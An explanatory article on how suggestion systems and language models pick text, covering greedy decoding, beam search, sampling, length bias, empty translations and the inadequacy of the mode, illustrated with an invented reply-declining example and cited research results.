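# Greedy text suggestions and the user's intended meaning

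## What a suggestion system optimises and what the user wants

A suggestion system is software that proposes or inserts text its user has not yet written. Autocorrect replaces a single mistyped word, predictive keyboards and email programs offer the next few words, code editors complete a line or a function, and chat assistants draft whole replies. All of them score candidate texts and offer one that scores well. The score has to be something a computer can calculate, such as the probability of the next word or the rate at which people accept suggestions. The user wants a recipient to understand a particular thing, or a program to do a particular thing, and this is harder to define. A text can score well without doing what the user wants.

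In an invented example, Priya's manager writes, "Are you still OK to cover Thursday?" Priya's childcare has fallen through and she wants to decline. She types "Thursday", and her keyboard suggests "works for me". The phrase is grammatical and polite, and it may well be the most common continuation of "Thursday" in reply to that question. If Priya taps it in a hurry, she agrees to a shift she cannot work.

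A system's objective is the quantity that developers train or run it to maximise. The objective is a proxy if it stands in for something harder to measure. The intended meaning is what the user wants the recipient to understand, or the program to do, whatever the exact wording. For example, "Thursday won't work, sorry" and "I can't do Thursday after all" have the same intended meaning, though they share few words. "Thursday works" means the opposite of "Thursday won't work" despite looking similar.

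### The probability of a text

Most current suggestion systems contain a language model, a program that takes some text and returns a probability for every token that could come next (a token is a word or part of a word). The probability of a longer text follows from these by multiplication. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, state the rule for machine translation, but it is the ordinary chain rule of probability and holds for any text y₁, …, yₙ that follows a context x:

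P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability of a text is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of each later token given everything before it. For example, if a model gives "works" a probability of 0.5 after "Thursday", then "for" 0.6 and "me" 0.9 (these numbers are invented), the probability of "works for me" after "Thursday" is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27. Programs usually add logarithms instead of multiplying, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Because every factor is below one, a text becomes less probable as it grows, which matters when a system compares short candidates with long ones.

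The 0.27 means, roughly, that an estimated 27% of all messages that reach this point continue this way. Priya's childcare affects the number only if it has left some trace in the model's input text.

### Training, picking and judging

The builders of a suggestion system must decide what to train the model to predict, how to pick a text from its probabilities, and how to judge the result. These decisions can be inconsistent. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes all three for the Gmail feature that completes a sentence while the user types it.

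The Gmail Smart Compose team trained its models on about 8 billion English emails to maximise the log probability of what people had written. To pick a suggestion, they used beam search, which keeps several partial texts alive at each step. They ranked the candidates by log probability adjusted for length and displayed the top one only if its score cleared a threshold. Before release, they judged the models by log perplexity, which falls as the model gives the real text more probability, and by ExactMatch, the share of triggered suggestions that match word for word what the writer went on to type. For a later personalised version, they also reported how often users clicked on suggestions.

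Even the two offline measures can rank models differently. A large Transformer (the type of neural network behind most current language models) beat an older recurrent network on log perplexity, 2.90 to 3.13, but did slightly worse on ExactMatch, 67.7% to 68.3%. Chen and colleagues suspect that perplexity improves mostly where a model has low confidence, which is where Smart Compose tends to display nothing. Neither measure tests for meaning. If Priya had written "Thursday won't work", ExactMatch would have counted the suggestion "Thursday is impossible" as a miss.

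Theory also supports treating how a system picks its text separately from how its model is trained. Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, assume a model whose next-token probabilities have converged on the true ones, so that any remaining fault lies in how a system uses them, and compare two goals. If the goal is to produce text distributed as human text is, drawing each token at random according to its probability is always right, and a method that returns the same text every time fails unless only one text was possible. But any chance of drawing a worse answer makes a method suboptimal when the goal is to return the single best one. They conclude that the user's intent should determine how a system picks its text. By intent they mean the kind of task, such as looking something up or writing something new, which is much coarser than what Priya means to tell her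 manager.

### Search error, model error and objective mismatch

A suggestion can go wrong at each of these stages, and each stage needs a different fix. The first two terms below are standard in machine translation, and the review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) defines them in much the same way. The examples are invented and again use Priya's message.

- Search error: the algorithm fails to find the text that its own model scores highest. The model gives the complete refusal a higher probability than the complete acceptance, but the search drops the refusal early because "won't" is a less likely next word than "works".
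- Model error: the model scores a worse text above a better one, so that perfect search would return the worse one. Priya has already written "no childcare on Thursday" earlier in the thread, and the model still scores "works for me" above a refusal.
- Objective mismatch: the system computes and maximises its score correctly, but maximising it does not serve the user. The developers tune the keyboard for the share of suggestions that users tap, and Priya's hurried tap goes into their records as a success.

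Search error arises partly from how models are trained. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) points out that the usual training loss makes a model good at predicting the next word without regard to the whole sequence, and that the most likely sequence may contain a word that is not the most likely choice at its position.

One can tell a search error from a model error by comparing the score of a text known to be correct with the score of the system's output. If the correct text scores higher but the search missed it, the search is at fault. *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025) applies this test to speech transcripts and finds search errors in at most 1% of cases, with model errors far more common. In translation, Stahlberg and Byrne found that beam search with ten partial texts missed the model's top-scoring translation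 for 57.7% of sentences. Most of the gap between these figures could come from how errors were counted, though the systems also differ. Stahlberg and Byrne wrote a slow, exact search that always finds the top-scoring translation, and they counted every sentence where beam search missed it. The speech study counted a miss only when the missed text was the correct one. A high rate of search error therefore does not by itself show that users got worse text.

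Model error and objective mismatch are harder to tell apart, because "worse" can mean a worse estimate or a worse result for the user. One test is whether a more accurate model of the same quantity would fix the problem. If Priya's keyboard didn't take her earlier message into account, that is model error, and a better estimate of what people write after such a message would help. A keyboard that maximises taps has a mismatched objective, which estimating taps more accurately would not fix.

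Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, trace the phrase "objective mismatch" to a branch of reinforcement learning in which an agent learns a model of its surroundings and then uses it to carry out a task. The most accurate model does not necessarily lead to the best performance on the task. They find a similar gap in language models, which are scored on individual tokens during training but almost always evaluated on the entire output.

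### When the information is missing

Suppose the search and the model are both perfect, and the system has exactly the right objective, which is to suggest the answer the user means to give. Suppose too that among people whose messages so far look just like Priya's, 60% mean to accept and 40% mean to decline. The system does best by always suggesting acceptance, and it is still wrong 40% of the time. If it chose at random, suggesting acceptance 60% of the time and refusal 40% of the time, it would be wrong 48% of the time.

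The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any method can reach. For a single case, *Bounds on the Bayes Error Given Moments* (2011) gives it as one minus the probability of the most likely class, or 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 here. A larger model trained on more text cannot get below 0.4 with the same input.

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, work out a general version. They treat the speaker's intended meaning M, the utterance U and the context C as random variables and split the listener's uncertainty, measured as entropy, into two parts:

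H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains once the listener has the words. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain even if the listener also knew the full context, and the second is the uncertainty that the context would remove. They use this to derive an upper limit on how often any system that has only the words can recover the meaning, no matter how much text it was trained on. Priya's childcare belongs to the second term because it is context that her manager might have but the keyboard lacks.

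The fit to suggestion systems is only approximate. Cheng and Cotterell count earlier conversation as part of the context, and an email program often has access to some of it. But their listener has the finished utterance, while a suggestion system has only its first few words. Given the same surrounding context, the system's uncertainty about the meaning is on average at least as large as the listener's.

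*Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026) offers a small piece of evidence. It compares continuations of a dialogue produced with and without knowledge of the speaker's goal. Only a small proportion of those produced without the goal also appeared among those produced with it. This proportion rose with more context, but most of the gap remained in these data.

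Smart Compose ran into the same difficulty in practice. When a user wrote about meeting an investor next week, the model suggested "Did you want to meet him", and for a nurse it suggested "her". Chen and colleagues rightly report this as gender bias, but it is also a case where the text does not give the person's gender and the system fills in the likelier pronoun. They responded by removing every suggestion with a gendered pronoun. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Baan, Daheim and colleagues, 2023) discusses declining to guess as one option for such situations and asking the user a clarifying question as another. Both require the system to distinguish an ambiguous context from one that is merely unfamiliar to it, and Baan and colleagues note that most text generators do not represent the two separately.

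The model's probabilities are also not a reliable guide to the true odds. *What Comes Next?* (2023) compared generated responses with the variety of responses that people gave, and found the generators too uncertain in open-ended tasks such as conversation and too certain in constrained ones such as translation. A 60/40 split in the model's probabilities for Priya's answer may reflect a real split among people in her position, or it may just be a poor estimate.

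### Greedy at more than one scale

"Greedy" usually describes generating text one token at a time, taking the most probable next token at each step and never going back. A system can also be greedy with larger units. It is greedy at a given scale when it picks the option that scores best for the current unit, and the score doesn't include that choice's effect on what comes after or beside the unit.

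Autocorrect can be greedy when it chooses a single word. As Tang explains in *Autocorrect and Beyond*, it picks the candidate with the highest product of two probabilities, that of the word itself and that of the user's taps given that word. A reply bar with three buttons has to offer a set of suggestions. If the system scores each reply separately and shows the top three, Priya may get "Works for me", "Sounds good" and "Yes, see you then". With the 60/40 split, all three are useless to the 40% who want to decline. Replacing the third with "Sorry, I can't" would give everyone something to tap.

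The largest scale is the conversational turn. Lambert and Calandra explain that the usual method for training chat assistants on human preferences treats the entire response as one action, gives the model one reward for it, and allows no further actions for that prompt. The reward does not account for what happens after the answer, such as the user sending a confused follow-up or wasting an afternoon.

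A system can be greedy at one scale but not at another. Smart Compose searches over several partial texts when it builds a suggestion, so it does not choose greedily token by token. It then displays the highest-scoring candidate, but the score does not account for how the rest of the email will go. Improving the search within a sentence would not make this choice of suggestion less greedy.

### Evidence of a missed meaning

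Nobody can observe a user's intent directly, so a claim that a suggestion missed it is harder to support than a claim about probabilities. Because ordinary emails and text messages don't record what the writer meant, Cheng and Cotterell had to test their theorems on artificial languages and on tasks such as colour reference, where the data include the speaker's intended meaning.

People who cannot rely on speech can be limited to 2 words per minute when entering text with a communication aid, compared with more than 150 for speech (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026, *It's Complicated*). At that speed, a user has good reason to accept a phrase that is only roughly right, so acceptance is weak evidence that the phrase carried the intended meaning. Frisch and colleagues propose tracking corrections, including when users let a close-enough prediction stand and when they feel compelled to edit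 it. They also propose checking whether a message achieved its purpose and having users review their own logs to rate the accuracy of assisted messages. They have not yet tested these proposals with users, and they concede that measuring intent remains a significant challenge.

The strongest evidence comes from studies that fix the intended meaning before any suggestion appears. An experimenter can give participants a goal, such as declining the Thursday shift, and then check whether a reader of the finished message understands that they declined. These tasks are less realistic, since people in daily life write their own thoughts. Copying a set phrase makes errors easy to count but is even less like ordinary writing. In free writing, a user's later statement that "this is not what I meant" is good evidence, and so is a quick retraction. A mismatch between the suggestion and the words the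 user eventually typed is much weaker evidence, because a paraphrase would produce it too.

It also matters whether the user accepted the suggestion and sent it. Counting the wrong suggestions shown on screen overstates the damage, since users can ignore them, while counting corrections misses errors like Priya's, which she didn't correct because she hadn't noticed what she tapped.

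## How greedy decoding picks words and what it overlooks

Decoding is the step that turns a language model's next-token probabilities into a text. Greedy decoding is the simplest way to do it:

1. Give the model the context and the text so far, and compute the probability of every possible next token.
2. Take the token with the highest probability (the "argmax" in mathematical notation).
3. Append that token to the text.
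4. Repeat until the chosen token is the special one that marks the end, or until the text reaches a length limit.

At step t, greedy decoding chooses the most probable next token, yₜ = argmaxᵥ P(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), where v ranges over the vocabulary. It does not revise earlier tokens, and *Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the resulting text is in general not the most probable one.

### A reply to "Are you free tonight?"

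Suppose a friend asks "Are you free tonight?" and a system drafts a reply of exactly two words, each counted as one token. The probabilities below are invented.

| First token | Second token | Probability of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| I (0.5) | can (0.55) | 0.275 |
| I (0.5) | can't (0.45) | 0.225 |
| Sorry (0.4) | no (0.9) | 0.36 |

Greedy decoding takes "I", because 0.5 is more than 0.4, and then "can". It returns "I can", with a probability of 0.275. This is a search error, because the most probable reply is "Sorry, no", at 0.36. The two refusals together have a probability of 0.585, so the system suggests accepting even though, by the model's estimate, the user probably wants to decline.

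Greedy decoding makes its mistake at the first word. It picks "I" over "Sorry" because 0.5 is higher than 0.4, but the 0.5 is the combined probability of every reply that starts with "I", including both an acceptance and a refusal. One step later, the 0.5 splits almost in half between those two replies, while nearly all of the 0.4 stays with "no".

Translation has the same problem. *Decoding from language models* (Iyyer, 2021) uses the French sentence "les pauvres sont démunis", which means "the poor don't have any money". A greedy system that has written "the poor are" has to continue from there because it cannot go back and replace "are" with "don't".

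### Beam search on the same numbers

The number of partial texts that beam search keeps at each step is its width, k. With a width of 2, it handles the example like this:

1. It keeps both "I" (0.5) and "Sorry" (0.4).
2. It extends both and ranks the results: "Sorry, no" (0.36), "I can" (0.275), "I can't" (0.225). It keeps the top two.
3. Both are complete, so it returns the better one, "Sorry, no".

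Beam search takes more computation than greedy decoding. In this example, greedy decoding runs the model twice, once per token, while beam search runs it three times, once for the first token and once for each of the two partial texts. For a text of n tokens, greedy decoding needs n runs and beam search with k partial texts needs about 1 + k(n − 1), so a long text takes nearly k times as much computation. Computers can process the partial texts in parallel, so the waiting time usually grows by less than the amount of work, but they need memory for each one. Checking every possible text is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens.

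Beam search can also miss the most probable text. Suppose the invented probabilities for the first token were instead 0.4 for "I", 0.3 for "Yes" and 0.28 for "Sorry", with the probabilities of the words after "I" and "Sorry" unchanged. "Sorry, no" would then have a probability of 0.252, and "I can" would have 0.22. If no reply starting with "Yes" gets above 0.22, "Sorry, no" is still the most probable reply, but a beam of width 2 drops "Sorry" at the first step and returns "I can". A width of 3 would fix this case. Iyyer gives 5 to 10 as the usual range.

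Beam search also needs a correction when candidates differ in length. A common one, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), divides the log probability by the text's length raised to a power between 0.6 and 1. The system then maximises this adjusted score, so the developers' choice of power can determine whether it picks a short reply or a long one.

### Sampling and temperature

With the original numbers, sampling each token according to its probability would produce "I can" 27.5% of the time and one of the two refusals 58.5% of the time. The model would refuse more often than not, as its estimates imply, but it could give opposite answers to the same question asked twice.

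A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the system raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. In the example, if a single other token has the remaining 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 raises "I" from 0.5 to about 0.6 and lowers "Sorry" from 0.4 to about 0.38. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches zero, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the draw turns into greedy decoding. Two other common settings exclude unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p.

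### Why products search narrowly

One reason to use greedy decoding or a narrow beam is speed. A keyboard or code editor has to produce its suggestion before the next keystroke makes it out of date, and each additional partial text the decoder tracks adds computation.

Greedy decoding also makes text easier to display, because it never changes a token and so can show each one immediately. In beam search, the leading candidate can change. In the example, "I" leads after the first step and "Sorry, no" after the second, so a program that had already displayed "I" would have to erase it. The program could avoid this by waiting until the search is complete, but the user would then see the text later.

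In principle, greedy decoding also gives the same output for the same input, which makes faults easier to reproduce and test results easier to compare.

In some cases a wider search would gain nothing. If the output is a single token, greedy decoding always finds the most probable text, because there are no later steps to overlook. This covers many one-word suggestions, though a keyboard that decodes a whole sentence of key taps still has to search over sequences. Greedy decoding is also safe when the probabilities are sharply peaked. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of "The capital of France is", where "Paris" has a probability of 0.92, so any continuation that starts with a different token has a probability of at most 0.08.

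For longer texts, if the greedy text has a probability above one half, it must be the most probable text, because the probabilities of all texts add up to one. Ten tokens at 0.95 each have a product of about 0.6, which is high enough. Ten tokens at 0.9 each have a product of about 0.35, which is too low to guarantee this, though the greedy text may still be the most probable. "I can", at 0.275, is well below one half.

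### Greedy decoding against sampling

Greedy decoding has performed well on tasks with a checkable answer. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, compared it with sampling at a temperature of 1 without excluding unlikely tokens. They drew 16 to 128 samples per question and averaged the scores. The table shows the greedy score, then the sampling average, for three of the models.

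| Benchmark | GPT-4-Turbo | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 89.6 / 84.1 | 58.5 / 31.8 | 67.7 / 48.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5 / 83.8 | 67.6 / 64.4 | 83.5 / 72.0 |
| MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | 82.6 / 82.4 | 47.8 / 50.7 | 64.4 / 61.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open requests) | 49.6 / 50.1 | 26.8 / 29.2 | 18.2 / 19.1 |

Greedy decoding beat sampling by the widest margin on programming, where one badly chosen token can break the whole answer. Sampling did slightly better on AlpacaEval, a set of fairly simple open-ended requests. These models are from 2024. Unrestricted sampling at a temperature of 1 is also a weak baseline, because it leaves the probability of choosing unlikely tokens unreduced.

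A more recent comparison, *EVALOOOP* (2025), found almost no difference between greedy decoding and sampling. It measures how many rounds of a repeated programming task a model can sustain, up to ten. Across 13 models, the average was 6.38 rounds with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling. The rest of the paper's experiments used greedy decoding because it is easier to reproduce.

Greedy decoding can produce a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Song and colleagues present one GSM8K question as a success for greedy decoding. Manny has paid $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents won't sign him up again if the cost works out at more than $10 per class attended. He has to attend at least six, so he can miss four. The greedy answer calculates that each class costs $6, then subtracts that 6 from 10 to get "4 classes". This subtracts a price from a number of classes, and the result is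 correct only because $60 divided by ten classes and $60 divided by $10 per class both give 6. Sampling got the question wrong 89% of the time. The benchmark marks the greedy answer correct, but a student who wanted to understand the problem would learn the wrong method from it.

### Loops in reasoning models

Greedy decoding does much worse with reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave several open models problems from a US high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it had learned from, looped in 4%. The small model looped in 51% of its responses to hard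 problems, compared with 13% for easy ones.

According to *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025), once greedy decoding enters a loop, it keeps repeating until it reaches the length limit, because each repetition makes the next more probable and the algorithm keeps only one candidate text.

Pipis and colleagues trace the start of these loops mainly to the model. In one case, they took the small student model's text from just before its final loop and had the teacher continue it, also greedily. The teacher made progress instead of getting stuck. They explain the difference by supposing that the correct next step has a probability of 1 − p in the training data, and an easy step, such as restating a known fact, has a probability of p. A student that can't tell the correct step from n − 1 others does best in training by giving each of those n steps a probability of (1 − p)/n, while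 the easy step keeps its full p. In one of their artificial tasks, the correct step had a probability of 0.7, the easy step had 0.3, and there were five candidates for the correct step. The formula gives the correct step only 0.14, so greedy decoding takes the easy step, and takes it again when the same choice recurs.

This is mostly model error, though the comparison with the teacher doesn't rule out search error, since the student might still score some complete solution above the loop. A higher temperature largely stopped the loops, but the small models' responses remained longer than the teacher's, and Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap. They also found little looping in several models trained to follow instructions without writing out long reasoning. A suggestion of a few words has even less room for looping.

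### Wider search and current chat models

Whether a wider beam helps depends on the task. Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, note that beam search works remarkably well for translation but that others have found the stories it produces incoherent and repetitive. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, suggest that beam search suits tasks with fairly predictable output length. *Large Language Models* mentions code generation as a case where the improvement may justify the extra computation.

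In casual conversation, a wider beam can produce a more probable but less relevant reply. In a lecture, Iyyer shows a chatbot's answers to someone who says they save on groceries by eating mostly fresh, raw food. With a width of 1, the bot replies, "I love to eat healthy and eat healthy", which is clumsy but on topic. At widths of 6, 7 and 8, it asks, "What do you do for a living?", which is fluent but ignores what the person said and would fit almost any conversation. This is only one example, but *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* reports that conversational and creative systems had largely abandoned beam search by 2026. Some email programs still run it over a fixed list of replies, and *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) uses it to improve estimates of a model's uncertainty.

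Developers can no longer request greedy decoding from several leading chat models. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends a temperature of 1 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning. Google has since made Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore temperature, top-p and top-k, and future models will return an error if a request includes them. Developers who want more consistent output can instead write explicit rules into the model's instructions. Tech Dev Notes (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation, recorded the change on 21 July.

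Other companies appear to have imposed similar limits, though the evidence is second-hand. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message that rejects a temperature of 0.2 and allows only the default of 1. According to a table that users compiled in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, but GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p with reasoning switched off. OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, reports in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* and *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5 ignore all three settings.

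A default temperature of 1 suggests that a model samples its tokens, but where a company has removed the setting, outsiders can't tell exactly how the model picks them. Developers now often control the amount of reasoning instead. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that this model always thinks before it responds and an "effort" setting determines how much. Reasoning may reduce the problem with first words, even though the model still writes one token at a time. If the reasoning already contains "the user is busy tonight, so decline", the probabilities of "I can" and "Sorry, no" will probably be very different when the visible reply begins.

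### What better search cannot fix

A better search algorithm only gets closer to the text that the model scores highest. In translation, the model's scores were often the larger problem. Niehues, Cho and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Neural MT Search and Model Performance*, took the 50 best candidates that beam search found for each sentence. The model's own choices scored 31.96 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. Choosing the candidates closest to the human translation would have scored 41.81. The search had already found better translations, but the model ranked them too low. In a separate test on telephone conversations, they also had a model score candidates from a stronger system. It scored one of these above its own best candidate in only 2.5% of cases. The true rate of search errors could be higher, since neither list contains every possible translation.

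Song and colleagues found something similar with newer language models. The best of several answers sampled from a small model could match or beat GPT-4-Turbo. To pick out the best answer, a system needs a different way of scoring them, such as a second model trained to judge answers.

Even a perfect search over accurate probabilities can return the wrong meaning. If, in the first set of invented numbers, the model instead gives "no" a probability of 0.5 and "can't" 0.4 after "Sorry", the refusals still add up to 0.585, but they are split among "I can't" at 0.225, "Sorry, no" at 0.2 and "Sorry, can't" at 0.16. The most probable single reply is "I can", at 0.275. Greedy decoding, beam search and exhaustive search would all return it, because each scores one wording at a time and none adds up the different ways to decline. More thorough search can also make the output worse. Using exact search,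 Stahlberg and Byrne found that the model's top-scoring translation was often empty.

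## Why the most probable text is often the wrong text

For a given input, the mode of a language model is the complete text to which the model gives the highest probability. Greedy decoding and beam search both look for it with little computation. The empty translations from exact search show that a more probable text is not always better. A search error therefore doesn't always make the suggestion worse, and a perfect search may not return the best suggestion the model could offer.

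### Exact search and the empty translation

Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search relies on the fact that adding a token to a text always lowers its probability. The search starts with the score of the translation beam search found. It then builds translations token by token and abandons a partial one as soon as its score drops below that of the best complete translation so far, because no continuation could raise it. They ran the search with a Transformer on all 2,169 sentences of WMT15, a public English-German test set of news text.

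| Search | BLEU | Length ratio | Missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's top-scoring translation was empty. Wider beams found the top-scoring translation more often, but BLEU fell because the outputs became too short relative to the human translations. A beam of 100 took ten times as long as a beam of 10 and still missed the top-scoring translation for 53.6% of sentences.

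The cause is a bias towards short texts. An empty translation consists of a single token, the end marker. Suppose the model gives that token a probability of 0.001 at the first step, and gives each token of a good 20-token translation 0.7 (these numbers are invented). The good translation then has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, which is lower than that of the empty one. At 40 tokens, a good translation has a probability of about 0.0000006. In the experiment, the most probable translation was empty for almost every source sentence of more than 40 tokens. Beam search avoids this by accident, because the end marker ranks below many ordinary first words at the first step and a narrow beam drops it.

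Stahlberg and Byrne first tried requiring every translation to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence. Many of the results then clustered at 0.3 to 0.5 times the source length, still far too short. Next they divided each score by the length of the text. This corrected the length, but exact search then scored 36.4 BLEU on a subset of the sentences, below the 37.0 of a plain beam search of width 10. They concluded that translation systems of the time needed "just the right amount of beam search errors", which they called highly unsatisfactory. The problem extended beyond one architecture, since the most probable translation was empty for 25.8% to 47.7% of sentences in three other models.

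### How rarely the mode occurs

Stahlberg and Byrne treat the empty translations as model error. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that much of the problem comes from searching for the mode, the highest-scoring translation. They instead drew 1,000 random translations per sentence from models that translated between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali.

The probability was spread very thinly. On news text, the 1,000 draws between English and German covered less than a tenth of the total probability on average. For 46.7% of the English sentences, no German translation came up twice. When an empty translation appeared at all, it appeared about once in the 1,000 draws. Even the most probable text can therefore be one that almost never occurs. The random draws also matched the lengths of human translations reasonably well, while beam search mostly produced shorter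 ones. Eikema and Aziz use the term "inadequacy of the mode" for the failure of the most probable translation, the mode, to represent good translations.

The model and the rule for choosing its output both contribute to the problem. A model that outputs nothing once in a thousand tries has a small fault, which better training might remove. But only a system that always picks the single most probable text turns that fault into empty output for half of the sentences. Drawing a text at random from the model doesn't solve the problem either. On the test texts, a single draw averaged 22.4 across all language pairs on METEOR (another measure of closeness to a human translation), compared with 28.6 for beam search.

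### Repetitive text

In open-ended writing, the most probable text tends to repeat itself. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020) had GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, continue the opening paragraphs of web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times. Of the 5,000 passages produced by each method, 73.66% were repetitive with greedy decoding and 28.94% with beam search at a width of 16, compared with 0.28% for human text. In one example, beam search at a width of 32 continued a story about unicorns by repeating the name of a Mexican university.

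Search error can't explain this, because the model gives the repetitive text a higher probability than human text. Calculated from the perplexities in the paper, the geometric mean probability per token was about 0.68 in the beam search output and 0.08 in human text. The vast majority of phrases that Holtzman and colleagues tested, including random ones, also became more probable with each repetition. At beam widths of 64 and above, beam search stopped repeating and ended the text immediately, much as exact search did in translation.

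Sampling from the full distribution has the opposite fault. Tens of thousands of unlikely tokens together have enough probability that the model soon picks one, and the text becomes incoherent. Holtzman and colleagues introduced top-p sampling to exclude these tokens. With p at 0.95, only 0.36% of passages were repetitive, and the text was about as predictable to the model as human writing.

### Probability split across wordings

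Even when a model's probabilities are accurate, the most probable text can fail to express the most probable meaning, because the probability of one meaning can be split across several wordings, as with the earlier two-word replies. Suppose the model now assigns these probabilities to replies to "Are you free tonight?": "Yes" 0.30, "Maybe" 0.10, and 0.15 each for "No", "Sorry, can't", "Not tonight" and "I'm busy". "Yes" is the most probable reply, although the four refusals add up to 0.60. This could easily happen in practice, since people often add an apology or a reason when they refuse.

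*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how splitting probability between different wordings of the same answer can lead a language model to choose wrongly in multiple-choice tests, where it picks the option it scores highest. If the correct option is "computer", the model may have put part of its probability on "PC", which isn't on the list, so a wrong option can score highest. The paper proposes adjusting each option's score for how likely that option is in this kind of task generally.

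According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), competition from other wordings cannot change the choice if all unlisted texts together have less probability than the gap between the top two options. If the only options in the example were "Yes" and "No", the gap would be 0.15 and the unlisted texts would have 0.55, so competition could change the choice. The paper also describes the ideal correction, which is to add up the probabilities of all texts with the same meaning and choose the most probable meaning. In the example, refusal then wins by 0.60 to 0.30. This correction requires grouping texts by meaning, which developers can do in advance for a fixed list of replies but not for everything a model might write.

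### The amount of information in ordinary text

Another explanation that does not need a faulty model starts from what people use language for. In information theory, the information in a text y is −log P(y), so a predictable text carries little. The average over everything a model q might write is its entropy:

H(q) = −Σ q(y) log q(y)

In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) propose that text seems human when the information it contains is close to the average for human text. Text with much more information is hard to follow, and text with much less is dull. The most probable text has the least information of any, so it may fall well below the normal range. The "paradox" in the title is that quality rises with probability up to a point and then falls.

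*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) uses a biased coin to show that the most probable outcome can be untypical. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, so the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but anyone who saw it would be astonished. Each particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is far less probable, but there are so many of them (about 10²⁸) that one comes up roughly 8% of the time.

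To test the idea on text, Meister, Wiher and colleagues had people rate GPT-2 stories and another model's news summaries, generated with several decoding methods. They estimated the entropy for each prompt from 100 random draws. The information content of the human-written text and the three top-rated machine texts fell within one standard deviation of the entropy more often than chance would predict, and texts inside this range received higher ratings on average. The poorly rated stories mostly had too little information. These results support the hypothesis but show only a correlation, and the low-information texts may include many repetitive loops, which readers would dislike anyway.

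The hypothesis also concerns how natural a text seems and doesn't directly address its meaning. In the reply example, "Yes" carries 1.7 bits of information, each refusal carries 2.7, and the average is 2.5. The refusals are closer to the average, so here the hypothesis happens to favour the more probable meaning. But an acceptance with a probability of 0.15, such as "Sure, why not", would fit the hypothesis just as well as any refusal.

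### Noise and generalisation

A perfectly trained model's most probable output, its mode, can also be bad because the training data contain a little noise. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a task with many equally good outputs, in which a small share of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs. If a sentence has 20 good translations, a good one remains the mode as long as fewer than a third of the examples are bad. But a scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ good abstracts, each with so little probability that even one bad example in a trillion is far more than enough to make a bad output the mode, although a random draw would still almost always be good.

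Other kinds of noise make the most probable text cleaner than a random draw. If each word in a 100-word story has a one-in-ten chance of a random spelling error, a random draw will contain about ten errors, while the most probable story will have none. Looking for the most probable text therefore makes sense when there is one right answer and the errors vary, but much less sense when there are many good answers and the errors are always the same.

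Yoshida and colleagues found some support for this in translation. Without a length restriction, exact search had ranked the empty text above good translations. When they restricted the search to outputs of a fixed length of up to 12 tokens, the top-scoring translations were nearly always fluent and relevant, as long as that length allowed a full sentence.

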